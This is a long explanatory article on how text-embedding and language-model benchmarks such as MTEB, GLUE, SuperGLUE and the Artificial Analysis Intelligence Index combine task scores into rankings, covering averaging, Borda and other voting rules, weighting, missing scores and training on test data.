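MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, has an overall ranking, which KILT and MLPerf do not. It ranked models by their average score when it appeared in 2022, and its maintainers switched to a form of voting in 2025. Many of the models are designed mainly for one use, such as search, but can attempt most of the others, so they get a full set of scores. The ranking rule then determines how much their speciality counts towards their overall rank.

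### One list of numbers, several uses

A text-embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, an embedding, that stands for the text's meaning. The list has a fixed length, often about a thousand numbers. Similar texts should get similar lists, so a computer can compare huge numbers of texts with simple arithmetic. The usual measure for two lists u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

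where ‖u‖ is the length of u as a vector. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Google uses embeddings in its search engine, according to Hugging Face's *MTEB*.

Search, clustering and classification need different kinds of similarity. A search model has to place a short question near a long document that answers it, even though the question looks more like other questions. Clustering groups texts without labels, so the distances between many texts have to be consistent. In classification, a small classifier learns from labelled embeddings, which must preserve whatever the labels depend on. For example, a review praising a hotel's breakfast and one complaining about it should get the same label when sorting by topic, but different labels when sorting by sentiment.

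*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) collected 58 datasets covering eight types of task. The English ranking used 56 of them, covering seven types: search (which MTEB calls retrieval), clustering, classification, pair classification (for example, spotting duplicate questions), reranking a short list of search results, judging how similar two sentences are, and scoring machine-written summaries. The eighth type, bitext mining, matches sentences with their translations. The overall score was the plain mean of the 56 dataset scores.

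No model led on all seven English task types. ST5-XXL led on three, and four other models led on one each. Muennighoff and colleagues describe a field split between models for search and models for similarity. The ST5 and GTR model families illustrate this split best. They share an architecture that uses part of T5 and differ only in their fine-tuning data, so they are specialised only in their weights. GTR's developers used search data, and ST5's developers used language inference data. The largest GTR scored 6.2 points higher than the largest ST5 on retrieval, but 4.3 points lower on similarity and 6.0 points lower on classification.

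### Fifteen datasets for search, one for summaries

The table gives the published scores of the three models with the highest averages. The last row is calculated from these scores and gives each task type the same weight.

| Task type | Datasets | ST5-XXL | GTR-XXL | SGPT-5.8B-msmarco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 12 | **73.42** | 67.41 | 68.13 |
| Clustering | 11 | **43.71** | 42.42 | 40.35 |
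| Pair classification | 3 | 85.06 | **86.12** | 82.00 |
| Reranking | 4 | 56.43 | **56.65** | 56.56 |
| Retrieval | 15 | 42.24 | 48.48 | **50.25** |
| Similarity | 10 | **82.63** | 78.38 | 78.10 |
| Summaries | 1 | 30.08 | **30.64** | 24.75 |
| **Average over datasets** | 56 | **59.51** | 58.97 | 58.81 |
| **Average over task types** | | **59.08** | 58.59 | 57.16 |

SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, a model trained for search, had the best retrieval score of all the models tested but came third overall. ST5-XXL came first despite scoring eight points lower on retrieval. In the overall average, SGPT gained 2.15 points on ST5-XXL from retrieval but lost 2.85 on the other task types. Five more retrieval datasets with the same gap would have put SGPT just ahead of ST5-XXL.

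Retrieval supplied 15 of the 56 datasets and therefore 27% of the average, more than any other type. If each type had counted equally, retrieval's share would have been 14%, and SGPT would have dropped from third to eighth among the models tested. The original average therefore somewhat favored search models. This seems to have resulted from which datasets were available, since MTEB took its retrieval datasets from BEIR, an existing search benchmark. MTEB now reports both averages, which *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) lists as "Mean (Task)" and "Mean (Task Type)".

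Other specialized models did much worse. LaBSE was built to match translations and was strong at bitext mining, but the English average, on which it scored 45.21, did not include that task type. SPECTER, which learned from citations between scientific papers, scored 40.28, below the 41.97 of GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

### From an average to a vote

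In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 datasets in over 250 languages and selected 132 of the datasets for a multilingual ranking. They ranked models by Borda count, an election method, treating each dataset as a voter. If there are m models, the model in place r on a dataset gets m − r points, and the model with the most points over all the datasets comes first.

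The three models in the table show how this can change the winner. Suppose each task type is one voter. On classification, ST5-XXL gets two points, SGPT one and GTR-XXL none. Over all seven types, GTR-XXL wins with 9 points, ahead of ST5-XXL with 8 and SGPT with 4. ST5-XXL has the higher average but loses the vote because it came last of the three on both reranking and retrieval. Its reranking score was only 0.22 below the winner's, but it lost as many places there as on retrieval, where it was far behind.

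However, Enevoldsen and colleagues give every dataset a vote, so a task type with many datasets still has more influence. If each dataset in the example ranked the models in the same order as its task type's average, ST5-XXL would win with 70 points to 52 for GTR-XXL and 46 for SGPT. In the multilingual ranking, classification has 43 of the 132 datasets and retrieval has 18, so retrieval's share has fallen from 27% to 14%. That drop matters to a search specialist at least as much as the change from averaging to voting.

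Enevoldsen and colleagues justify the Borda count by citing earlier research that found it more robust for comparing language systems. They continued to publish the averages beside it. In their comparison of 12 models, the Borda count and the average produced the same top five in the multilingual ranking, in the same order. The main difference was that the vote placed multilingual-mpnet-base sixth, while its mean of 52.0 would place it eighth. This put it ahead of multilingual-e5-small, which has a mean of 55.5. Multilingual-mpnet-base had the best pair classification score of the 12 but was 18.5 points behind the leader on retrieval.

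In a separate ranking for Indian languages, the vote moved LaBSE from fifth by mean to seventh. On bitext mining, LaBSE scored about 15 points higher than the two models that overtook it, and on the single similarity dataset it scored more than 25 points higher. In a Borda count, a 25-point lead over another model counts no more than a one-point lead if no other model scores in between. The method therefore reduces the effect of a specialist's best results as well as its worst.

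By then, the best overall model was also closer to the best retrieval model. On the multilingual ranking, GritLM-7B led on retrieval with 58.3, 1.2 points ahead of the overall winner, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, compared with a gap of eight points in 2022. The datasets differ, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but training methods had also changed. The overall winner takes a short written instruction along with the text, and Enevoldsen and colleagues found that training with instructions improved results on every task type.

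### Rankings for a language, a profession or a task

MTEB is now a collection of leaderboards for groups of languages (such as European and Indian), single languages (such as French and Polish), and subjects (such as programming code and chemistry). The choice of leaderboard can matter more than the choice of ranking rule. For example, GritLM-7B came first on the European leaderboard and fifth on the Indian one, which Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute to pre-training mostly on English. Readers can also filter the results by domain, language and task, according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*.

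These rankings are also open to more kinds of system. MTEB (2025) announced support for search systems that do not produce embeddings, including cross-encoders, which read a question and a document together. Cross-encoders cannot produce the embeddings that clustering requires, but they can still appear on a retrieval leaderboard.

The retrieval leaderboard RTEB groups its datasets by fields such as law, finance, healthcare and code. Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026) described a post in which the company Octen said its Octen-Embedding-8B model had taken first place on RTEB. Octen credited artificial training data for specific fields, among other techniques. The model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so it is another specialist that relies on a shared, general embedding model.

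In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) reanalysed the December 2025 MTEB leaderboard. They ranked models in five languages and nine task types, and looked for those that stayed near the top under 15 scoring rules and different selections of datasets. Different models led on different task types, with bge-m3 first on bitext mining, Qwen3-Embedding-8B on classification and bilingual-embedding-large on retrieval. Octen's model was tuned for search but did best on similarity.

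Llama-embed-nemotron-8b was a strong all-rounder in all five languages. The all-rounders that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues highlight were among the top ten on six or seven of the nine task types, so a user with a single task could often find something better. On retrieval, the best models were specialists, including jina-embeddings-v3, which has 570 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues say specialists succeeded on retrieval partly because the study counted only open models whose developers had not trained them on the datasets in question.

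### Specialised parts inside a shared model

jina-embeddings-v3 is hard to classify as either general or specialised. Most of its weights are shared, but it has task-specific adapters, which are small sets of extra weights switched on for a particular use. *TabEmbed* (2026) reports five adapters, and *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) lists their uses as search, clustering, classification and text matching.

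The adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A shared table of weights W stays fixed, and the adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA.

In this model, a table W with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million weights. At the model's rank of 4, B has 1,024 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they have 8,192 weights, less than 1% of W. A developer can therefore add a specialised version for each use without storing another full model, whereas the BERT entry on GLUE needed nine full fine-tuned copies.

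The model also needs to know which adapter to use. McCann and colleagues refused to give their ten separate decaNLP models a total because there was no mechanism for choosing between them. In *Maintaining MTEB*, by contrast, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) explain that MTEB tells each model the type of task, and that jina-embeddings-v3 uses this information to load the right adapter. They consider providing the task type realistic because a user would normally know it. One entry can therefore have specialised parts for several task types and still receive an overall rank.

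The design has done well on MTEB, though not on every task. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024), a survey, reports that jina-embeddings-v3 beat multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a model of similar size with a related base model, on all multilingual tasks. *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) reports more mixed results in two tables of scores by task type. The model with adapters leads on the mean over datasets in both tables (66.9 to 65.7 and 62.1 to 60.2) but trails on clustering by three to four points in both. Its lead in the first table depends on classification, where it scores 85.4 against 75.3. Without classification, the other model would be slightly ahead on the average over task types. The two models also had different training data, so these scores cannot show how much the adapters contributed.

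Adapters have a practical drawback that no MTEB score measures. A company that wants to search and cluster the same documents can use one set of embeddings from an ordinary model for both tasks. With separate adapters, it would have to process the documents twice and store two sets of embeddings.

### Training on the benchmark's own data

A model can also specialise in MTEB itself. Entrants to GLUE normally fine-tuned their models on each task's training data, but MTEB is supposed to show how a model will do on new texts, so training on data from the same sources as its tests can make a model look better than it is. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed in 2022 that two small models did unusually well on a reranking dataset, probably because they had trained on part of it. They ignored such overlaps because they expected the effect to be insignificant in an average over enough datasets. That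 assumption holds if a model has trained on one or two of the datasets, but not if it has trained on many.

According to Chung and colleagues, by 2025 the highest-ranking models on the older English leaderboard owed their scores to training on the benchmark's tasks. In *x-tabdeveloping's Zero shot* (2025), a public discussion among MTEB's developers, a developer of the competing model family Arctic Embed complained that leading search models had trained on data from nearly half of the benchmark's datasets, so nobody could tell whether they were better or just overfitted. In his team's tests, some strong competitors did much worse on a little-known dataset they had not trained on.

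The maintainers first responded with a zero-shot score,

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training) / (all benchmark datasets).

The developers of e5-mistral-7b-instruct trained it on about two of the 41 datasets in the newer English benchmark, so it gets a score of 95%, the share of datasets it was not trained on. At first the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid models from developers who had been honest about their data but still showed models from secretive ones. The maintainers replaced the filter with a less strict system that displays the information beside each model. They had also left two popular training datasets out of the newer English benchmark. Three small English models did worse on it, probably because they had been trained on those two datasets.

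The next response was to keep some of the tests secret. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) says that existing benchmarks encourage "teaching to the test", and presents RTEB as a mix of public datasets and private ones that only the maintainers can run. Some models already scored notably lower on the private datasets. Comparing public and private scores is particularly useful for a specialised model, since it can help a buyer tell a model that is good at legal search from one that has learned the public legal datasets.

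The leaderboard no longer shows this comparison. MTEB's maintainers have since changed the code to temporarily remove the private results from RTEB's summary table and base the Borda ranking on the public datasets alone. The leaderboard page, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, still had a notice of the removal at the end of November 2026.

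## Ranking the same results by different rules

MTEB's switch from an average to a vote changed the order of some models without any new tests. Several research groups have similarly re-ranked systems on GLUE, SuperGLUE and other benchmarks, keeping the published task scores and changing only the rule that combines them. Their work helps separate the complaint that averaging is a poor way to combine results, which a better rule might fix, from the complaint that no single ranking can be fair to a system built for one task.

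### Tasks as voters

Most of these studies borrow from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Each task is a voter, each system is a candidate, and the ranking of systems on a task is a ballot. In this invented example, each system comes first on one task, second on another and last on the third:

| System | Translation | Reading | Summaries | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Borda points |
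|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 50 | 64 | **68.0** | **66.0** | **64.2** | 3 |
| B | 60 | **72** | 61 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 3 |
| C | 55 | 70 | **66** | 63.7 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 3 |

A beats B on translation and summaries. B beats C on translation and reading, and C beats A on reading and summaries. Majority voting therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so it gives no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. A Borda count, the method MTEB uses, ends in a three-way tie. The plain average puts A first because A leads by 30 points on translation.

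The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three systems. No rule that turns the task rankings into one consistent overall order can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If A ranks above B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
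- No single task always determines the overall order.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how those two rank on each task, and not on any other system.

The Borda count fails the last condition. Suppose a system D joins the example with 58 on translation, 71 on reading and 50 on summaries. D is worse than B on all three tasks, but it beats C on two and A on one. B now has six points, A five, C four and D three. B's developer could therefore win the vote by entering a slightly worse version of the same system.

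Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, notes that benchmarks, unlike elections, have measured scores and can avoid the problem by using them. The plain averages for A, B and C do not change when D is added, but they still depend on the scale of each task's scores.

### Re-ranking GLUE and SuperGLUE

Shavrina and Malykh took four leaderboards as they stood in May 2021 and replaced the plain average with two other means. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

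G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n),  H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

The geometric and harmonic means both penalise low scores more than the plain average does, so uneven systems do worse under them. In the invented example, A's lead over B shrinks from 3.7 points on the plain average to 1.9 on the geometric mean and 0.3 on the harmonic mean. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

The estimate of human performance rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. The order did not change on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had still not reached human level on SuperGLUE.

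However, the choice of mean had little to do with these changes. The new means include the expert-written diagnostic sets, which the official averages leave out. On SuperGLUE's eight official tasks, DeBERTa leads people by 90.3 to 89.8 on the plain average and by 89.9 to 89.1 on the geometric mean. Adding the two diagnostic sets puts people ahead on both means, by 89.4 to 88.3 on the plain average.

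On GLUE, humans ranked first by geometric mean, with 86.9 to DeBERTa's 86.3, largely because they had no score on the diagnostic set, the hardest test for machines. DeBERTa's published mean fits its task scores only if it includes an eleventh score of about 53, presumably for that set, while the human mean fits ten scores without it. On the ten scores that both have, DeBERTa leads by 90.5 to 86.9. GLUE's designers had measured human performance on the diagnostic set at 80, and including that figure would make the two almost exactly level.

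In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) discarded the scores and combined the task rankings. They aimed for the Kemeny consensus, the overall order that has the fewest disagreements with those rankings. Each pair of systems in the opposite order on a task counts as one disagreement. In the invented example, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have four disagreements and the other three have five, so the cycle produces a tie under this rule too.

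Three systems have six possible orders, but the number grows so quickly that an exact search soon becomes impractical. Colombo and colleagues therefore used an approximation, the Borda count, to rank 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME. The top system by average stayed first on all three benchmarks. About 96% of pairs of systems kept their order on GLUE and SuperGLUE, and 91% did on XTREME, where the third-best system by average fell to sixth.

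The Borda ranking also changed less than the ranking by average when they removed some tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on a few tasks, and their ranking methods withstood more reversals than the average did. This is useful if a few tasks are faulty. But a task can also look unusual because a specialised system beats the usual leaders on it, and a rule that limits the influence of unusual tasks also limits the benefit of winning them.

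### Eight ways to count votes

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of voting rules. The last column of this table shows how each rule would treat a system that comes first on one task and last on all the others, in a benchmark with many tasks and systems.

| Rule | Who wins | The one-task leader |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The system with the most first places | Fairly high |
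| Dowdall | The most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | Fairly high |
| Borda | The most points, with one for each rival beaten on each task | Near the bottom |
| Threshold | The system with the fewest last places | At or near the bottom |
| Baldwin | The last system left after repeatedly removing the one with the lowest Borda score | Out early |
| Condorcet | A system that beats every rival on a majority of tasks, if there is one | Cannot win |
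| Copeland | The most rivals beaten by majority, minus the rivals lost to | Last |
| Minimax | The system whose worst majority defeat is smallest | Last or tied for last |

With nine tasks and 30 systems, a system that came first on one task and last on the other eight would get 29 Borda points, while a system that came tenth on every task would get 180. Under Dowdall, the system with one win would be ahead, 1.27 to 0.90. It would also be ahead under plurality, by one point to none.

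Rofin and colleagues applied five of the rules to complete rankings of 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE. Like the uneven system in the table, the human baseline did very well on some GLUE tasks and poorly on others. It ranked 15th by average and second under Plurality and Dowdall, but outside the top seven under Borda. On SuperGLUE, it won outright under Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. These changes are larger than those Colombo and colleagues found, because Plurality and Dowdall give first places much more weight than Borda does.

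Rofin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.41 between the Borda and average rankings on GLUE, compared with 0.92 in the earlier study. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that both rules put the same seven systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom.

The rules that are more favorable to specialists also have drawbacks. Under Plurality, 25 systems tied on GLUE because most systems didn't lead on any task. Rofin and colleagues also started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the first two swapped order. On GLUE this happened about nine times under Dowdall, eight under Borda, five under Plurality, three under Copeland and Minimax, and never under the average.

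### When tasks disagree

Specialised systems have the most to gain on benchmarks whose tasks produce very different rankings. Zhang and Hardt found that overall rankings are least stable on these benchmarks.

They measure diversity on a scale from 0, when every task ranks the models in the same order, to 1, when the task rankings are unrelated. Their second measure, sensitivity, is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If 40% of the answers are kept, the expected gaps between models on that task shrink to 40% of their former size, but the order of the models on the task stays the same. They then use a search program to look for the combination of changes that disturbs the overall ranking most.

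Diversity was 0.82 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the search could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs, and 0.16 on GLUE, where it could reverse 11%. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 across the score-based benchmarks and a weaker 0.61 across 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On these 11, Zhang and Hardt tested whether adding weaker models would change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of them, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

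It is debatable whether the changes to the score-based benchmarks were "irrelevant". Shrinking every gap on a task affects an average in the same way as reducing the task's weight, and the search could keep as little as about 1% of a task's answers, which few people would call a trivial change. But even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, the search could reverse 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The result is best read as a warning about weights. The weights hardly matter if all the tasks give much the same ranking, though a specialist then has little to win. When different systems lead on different tasks, the designer's choice of weights can decide which system comes first.

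Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, look for cases in which a consistent ranking is possible. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. The paper gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees that majority voting produces a consistent order while meeting Arrow's other requirements:

- The models can stand in a line such that each voter's ranking has a single peak, with models ranking lower the further they are from it in either direction.
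- Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter ranks one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
- No two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two conditions also need an odd number of voters. With three systems, the single-peak condition means one of them never comes last. The invented example fails it because A, B and C each come last on one task. This can easily happen with three specialists that are each poor at something.

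In the paper's experiments, the voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, on a single dataset, although the same mathematics applies to tasks. The main data come from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, and cover the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model therefore beat the next on two of the three metrics, which forms a cycle like the one in the invented example. A search over combinations of metrics found cycles on 51 of the 57 subjects.

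Cycles were much less common when the researchers did not search for them. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on every subject, and majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. At least one of the three conditions held on all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. But most of the sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often.

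The choice of metrics also mattered. Majority voting always gave a consistent order when all three metrics measured accuracy, but did so only 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. On OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the conditions, but majority voting still gave a consistent order on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full order contained a cycle.

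A consistent ranking can still be unhelpful to a specialised system. On questions about human ageing, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. The older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers and came second on accuracy and speed, so it won a majority vote across the three measures. Rankings are single-peaked when the models can be placed on a line so that, in each ranking, models place lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. Majority voting then tends to choose a model near the middle of the line, while a system built to excel at one thing is more likely to be at one end.

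### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's questions, as happened on MTEB. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on to put a given model first. They assume that training on a task's data gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. This makes cheating look easier than it is, but they make the same assumption for every ranking rule.

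Win rate, which ranks systems in the same order as a Borda count when there are no ties, was the hardest rule to cheat. On MMLU, a typical model would need perfect scores on about 78% of the subjects to come first by win rate, 51% by majority voting, 40% by median score and 28% by average score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, it would need perfect scores on 92% of the tasks by win rate and between 50% and 54% by the other rules. An average is easier to cheat because a huge gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many, whereas win rate counts only how many rivals a model beats on each task and ignores the margin.

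A specialised system can also make large gains on a few tasks without cheating, and a table of scores does not show how a developer achieved them. Suppose a team built a system that was perfect on a third of MMLU's subjects and ordinary on the rest. The average would often rank it first, but win rate usually would not. Organisers who use win rate to guard against this kind of cheating therefore also put specialised systems at a disadvantage, which they could avoid if they had another safeguard, such as keeping the test questions secret.

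HELM first ranked models by win rate because its tests have different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used average scores instead because a model's win rate depends on which other models are compared and can change a lot after small changes in scores.

### A system with one score

All these methods are easiest to apply when every system has a result on every task. A translation system may have a result on only one task, so the ranking rule needs a way to handle the missing results.

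*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024) handles missing scores by considering every ranking that the known scores allow. Suppose A beats B on a task and C has no score. The possible orders are C, A, B; A, C, B; and A, B, C. The method treats all three as equally likely, works out how often each system beats each of the others, and adds up the results over all the tasks as in a Borda count. On average, a system with no score on a task gets a middle place.

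To test the method, they randomly deleted scores from GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and GEM and compared each new ranking with the one from the complete data. Their method's rankings stayed closer to the original than those based on an average of the remaining scores, especially when between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing. The two methods often ranked different systems first, and on GLUE they had the same top system only 10% of the time.

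Random deletion is a good model of a lost file or a test that was too expensive to run. It is a poor model of a specialised system, whose scores are missing because it cannot do the other tasks or because nobody designed it for them. If such a system enters one task out of n and its rivals enter them all, its share of the maximum Borda score is

(n + 1) / 2n if it comes first, and (n − 1) / 2n if it comes last.

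With nine tasks, these shares are 56% and 44%. The best and worst translation systems in the world would both rank near the middle, so a one-task system's place is almost no guide to its quality. The method also rewards leaving results out, because a system that would finish in the bottom half on a task gets more points by not entering it.

Himmi and colleagues also provide a way to measure how uncertain a comparison is. If two systems have z tasks in common, the margin of error on the share of tasks that one of them wins is

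c = √(−ln δ / 2z),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For δ = 0.1 and a single shared task, c is 1.07, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. Even a system that won every time would need at least five shared tasks before the method could call it better overall. The test therefore gives the right answer for a one-task system, which is that there is not enough evidence to rank it, but the ranking gives it a place anyway.

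Rofin and colleagues handle missing results differently when they use majority voting, comparing two systems only on the tasks both have entered. On VALUE, a benchmark of 11 video-and-language datasets, people had results on only six, but they came first overall because they beat every model on a majority of the tasks they shared with it. By the same rule, a system that entered only one task and won it would beat every rival by one task to none and rank first overall.

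TAPE's protein results show how much the treatment of gaps can matter. Alignment led on two of the five tasks but had no scores on two others. These are its places among the seven methods when different rules are applied to the same published scores:

| Treatment of the two missing scores | Alignment's place |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero in a plain average | 6th |
| Average over all possible places (Himmi and colleagues) | 3rd |
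| Compare methods only on shared tasks, by majority (Rofin and colleagues) | 1st |

Alignment ranks third if it is credited with middling results it could not have achieved on two tasks, and first if those tasks are left out. Sixth place is closest to what alignment can do across all five tasks, but it doesn't show that alignment was the best of the seven on two others.

### What a better rule can fix

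Some complaints about averages have good technical solutions. Combining ranks instead of scores keeps differences in scale from deciding the winner. Ranking by win rate makes it harder to reach first place by training on a few of the tests. A rule can also include an explicit assumption about missing scores, so that a specialised system at least appears in the ranking.

Different weights can also help if the person choosing a system sets them. Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that would make each SuperGLUE system at least as good as every rival in head-to-head comparisons. Such weights existed for ten of the 22 systems, including T5, with half the weight on each of two question-answering tasks and none on the rest. The other 12 were not the best choice under any weights. A leaderboard could use this method to show which systems are worth considering and for what purpose. Any system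 that leads on a task would qualify, since a user could put all the weight on that task.

In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on accuracy, use of computing resources and social bias. DeBERTa was the most accurate but used the most computing resources. With 40% of the weight on accuracy and 30% on each of the other two categories, the smaller DistilBERT came first. When they first ranked the models within each category and then combined the three rankings with the same weights, ALBERT came first. Each ranking could suit some users, but publishing any one of them as the overall result would mean choosing the weights and the ranking method for everyone else.

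No rule can remove that limitation or be used to determine how a translation system would have done on tasks it never attempted. Even with complete results, a single ranking has only one first place. In the invented example, one user needs translation, another reading and a third summaries, and a different system is best at each. Whichever system ranks first overall, the best system for two of the three users will be lower on the list.

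## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a weighted score for general models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, an overall score whose publisher chooses the weights. It ranks general-purpose language models, and each model has to take all nine tests. Few task-specific systems could attempt more than one or two of them. The index can still affect such systems, because buyers use it to compare models and developers of general models have a reason to improve their models on whatever it tests.

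### Nine tests in four areas

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each account for 25% of the score. The table gives the weights and sizes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much a model would have to improve on one test to raise its index score by one point.

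| Area | Test | What the model does | Tasks or questions | Weight | Gain worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos for long business projects | 91 | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business applications | 657 | 5% | 131 tasks |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | 20 tasks |
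| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% | 9 tasks |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work by typing commands | 66 | 10% | 7 tasks |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows by typing commands | 70 | 15% | 5 tasks |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 4 problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts or admits not knowing them | 3,000 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing | 300 correct answers, or a hallucination rate 20 points lower |
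| | HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | 100 questions |

AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, which depends on how a model's work compares with that of other models. Raschka (2026), who calculates separate scores for the four areas, subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model therefore needs 133 more Elo points to gain one point on the index.

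Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science in version 5. It removed three tests: GDPval-AA (professional tasks from 44 occupations), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). It also replaced or revised the exam, fact-recall and physics tests.

### A one-point lead

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three individual tests, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but had only 46 points overall.

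Artificial Analysis published the top two models' results on four tests, which together make up half the index:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | **46** | 42 | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | **63** | −0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | **68** | 64 | +0.4 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61 | **72** | −1.1 |
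| **Together** | **50%** | | | **−0.7** |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead on this half, so Claude Opus 5.5 must gain about 1.7 points on the other half to lead by one overall. Moving seven percentage points of weight from the exam questions to the physics problems would make the two models about level. Raising the science area from 25% to about 35% and reducing the other three areas equally would have the same effect. These figures are approximate because the overall scores are rounded and Astra's physics result comes from its "high" effort setting, while its other results come from "max", which lets the model use more computation on each task.

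A modest change of weights could therefore change the winner, but the order is not arbitrary. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 58 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 69 on CritPt, is also ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on science. However, it is three points behind overall, and science would need about 65% of the weight for it to catch up.

Changes to the index in September 2026 had a similar effect. In version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the score, and the two models then tied at 53. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the new tests, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. In version 5, Fable scored at most 55 and trailed Astra by at least two points.

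Four other models kept their order through the same changes. On 1 September, before version 4.2, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, Claude Opus 5 at 63, Claude Fable 5 at 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. In version 4.3 they scored 53, 51, 50 and 47. The new tests lowered every score by at least 12 points.

The leading models have changed since version 5 came out. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis reported that the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had put OpenAI in second place. The leaders on individual tests have been more stable. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* still listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase at launch and was still first in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

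### A perfect specialist scores 15

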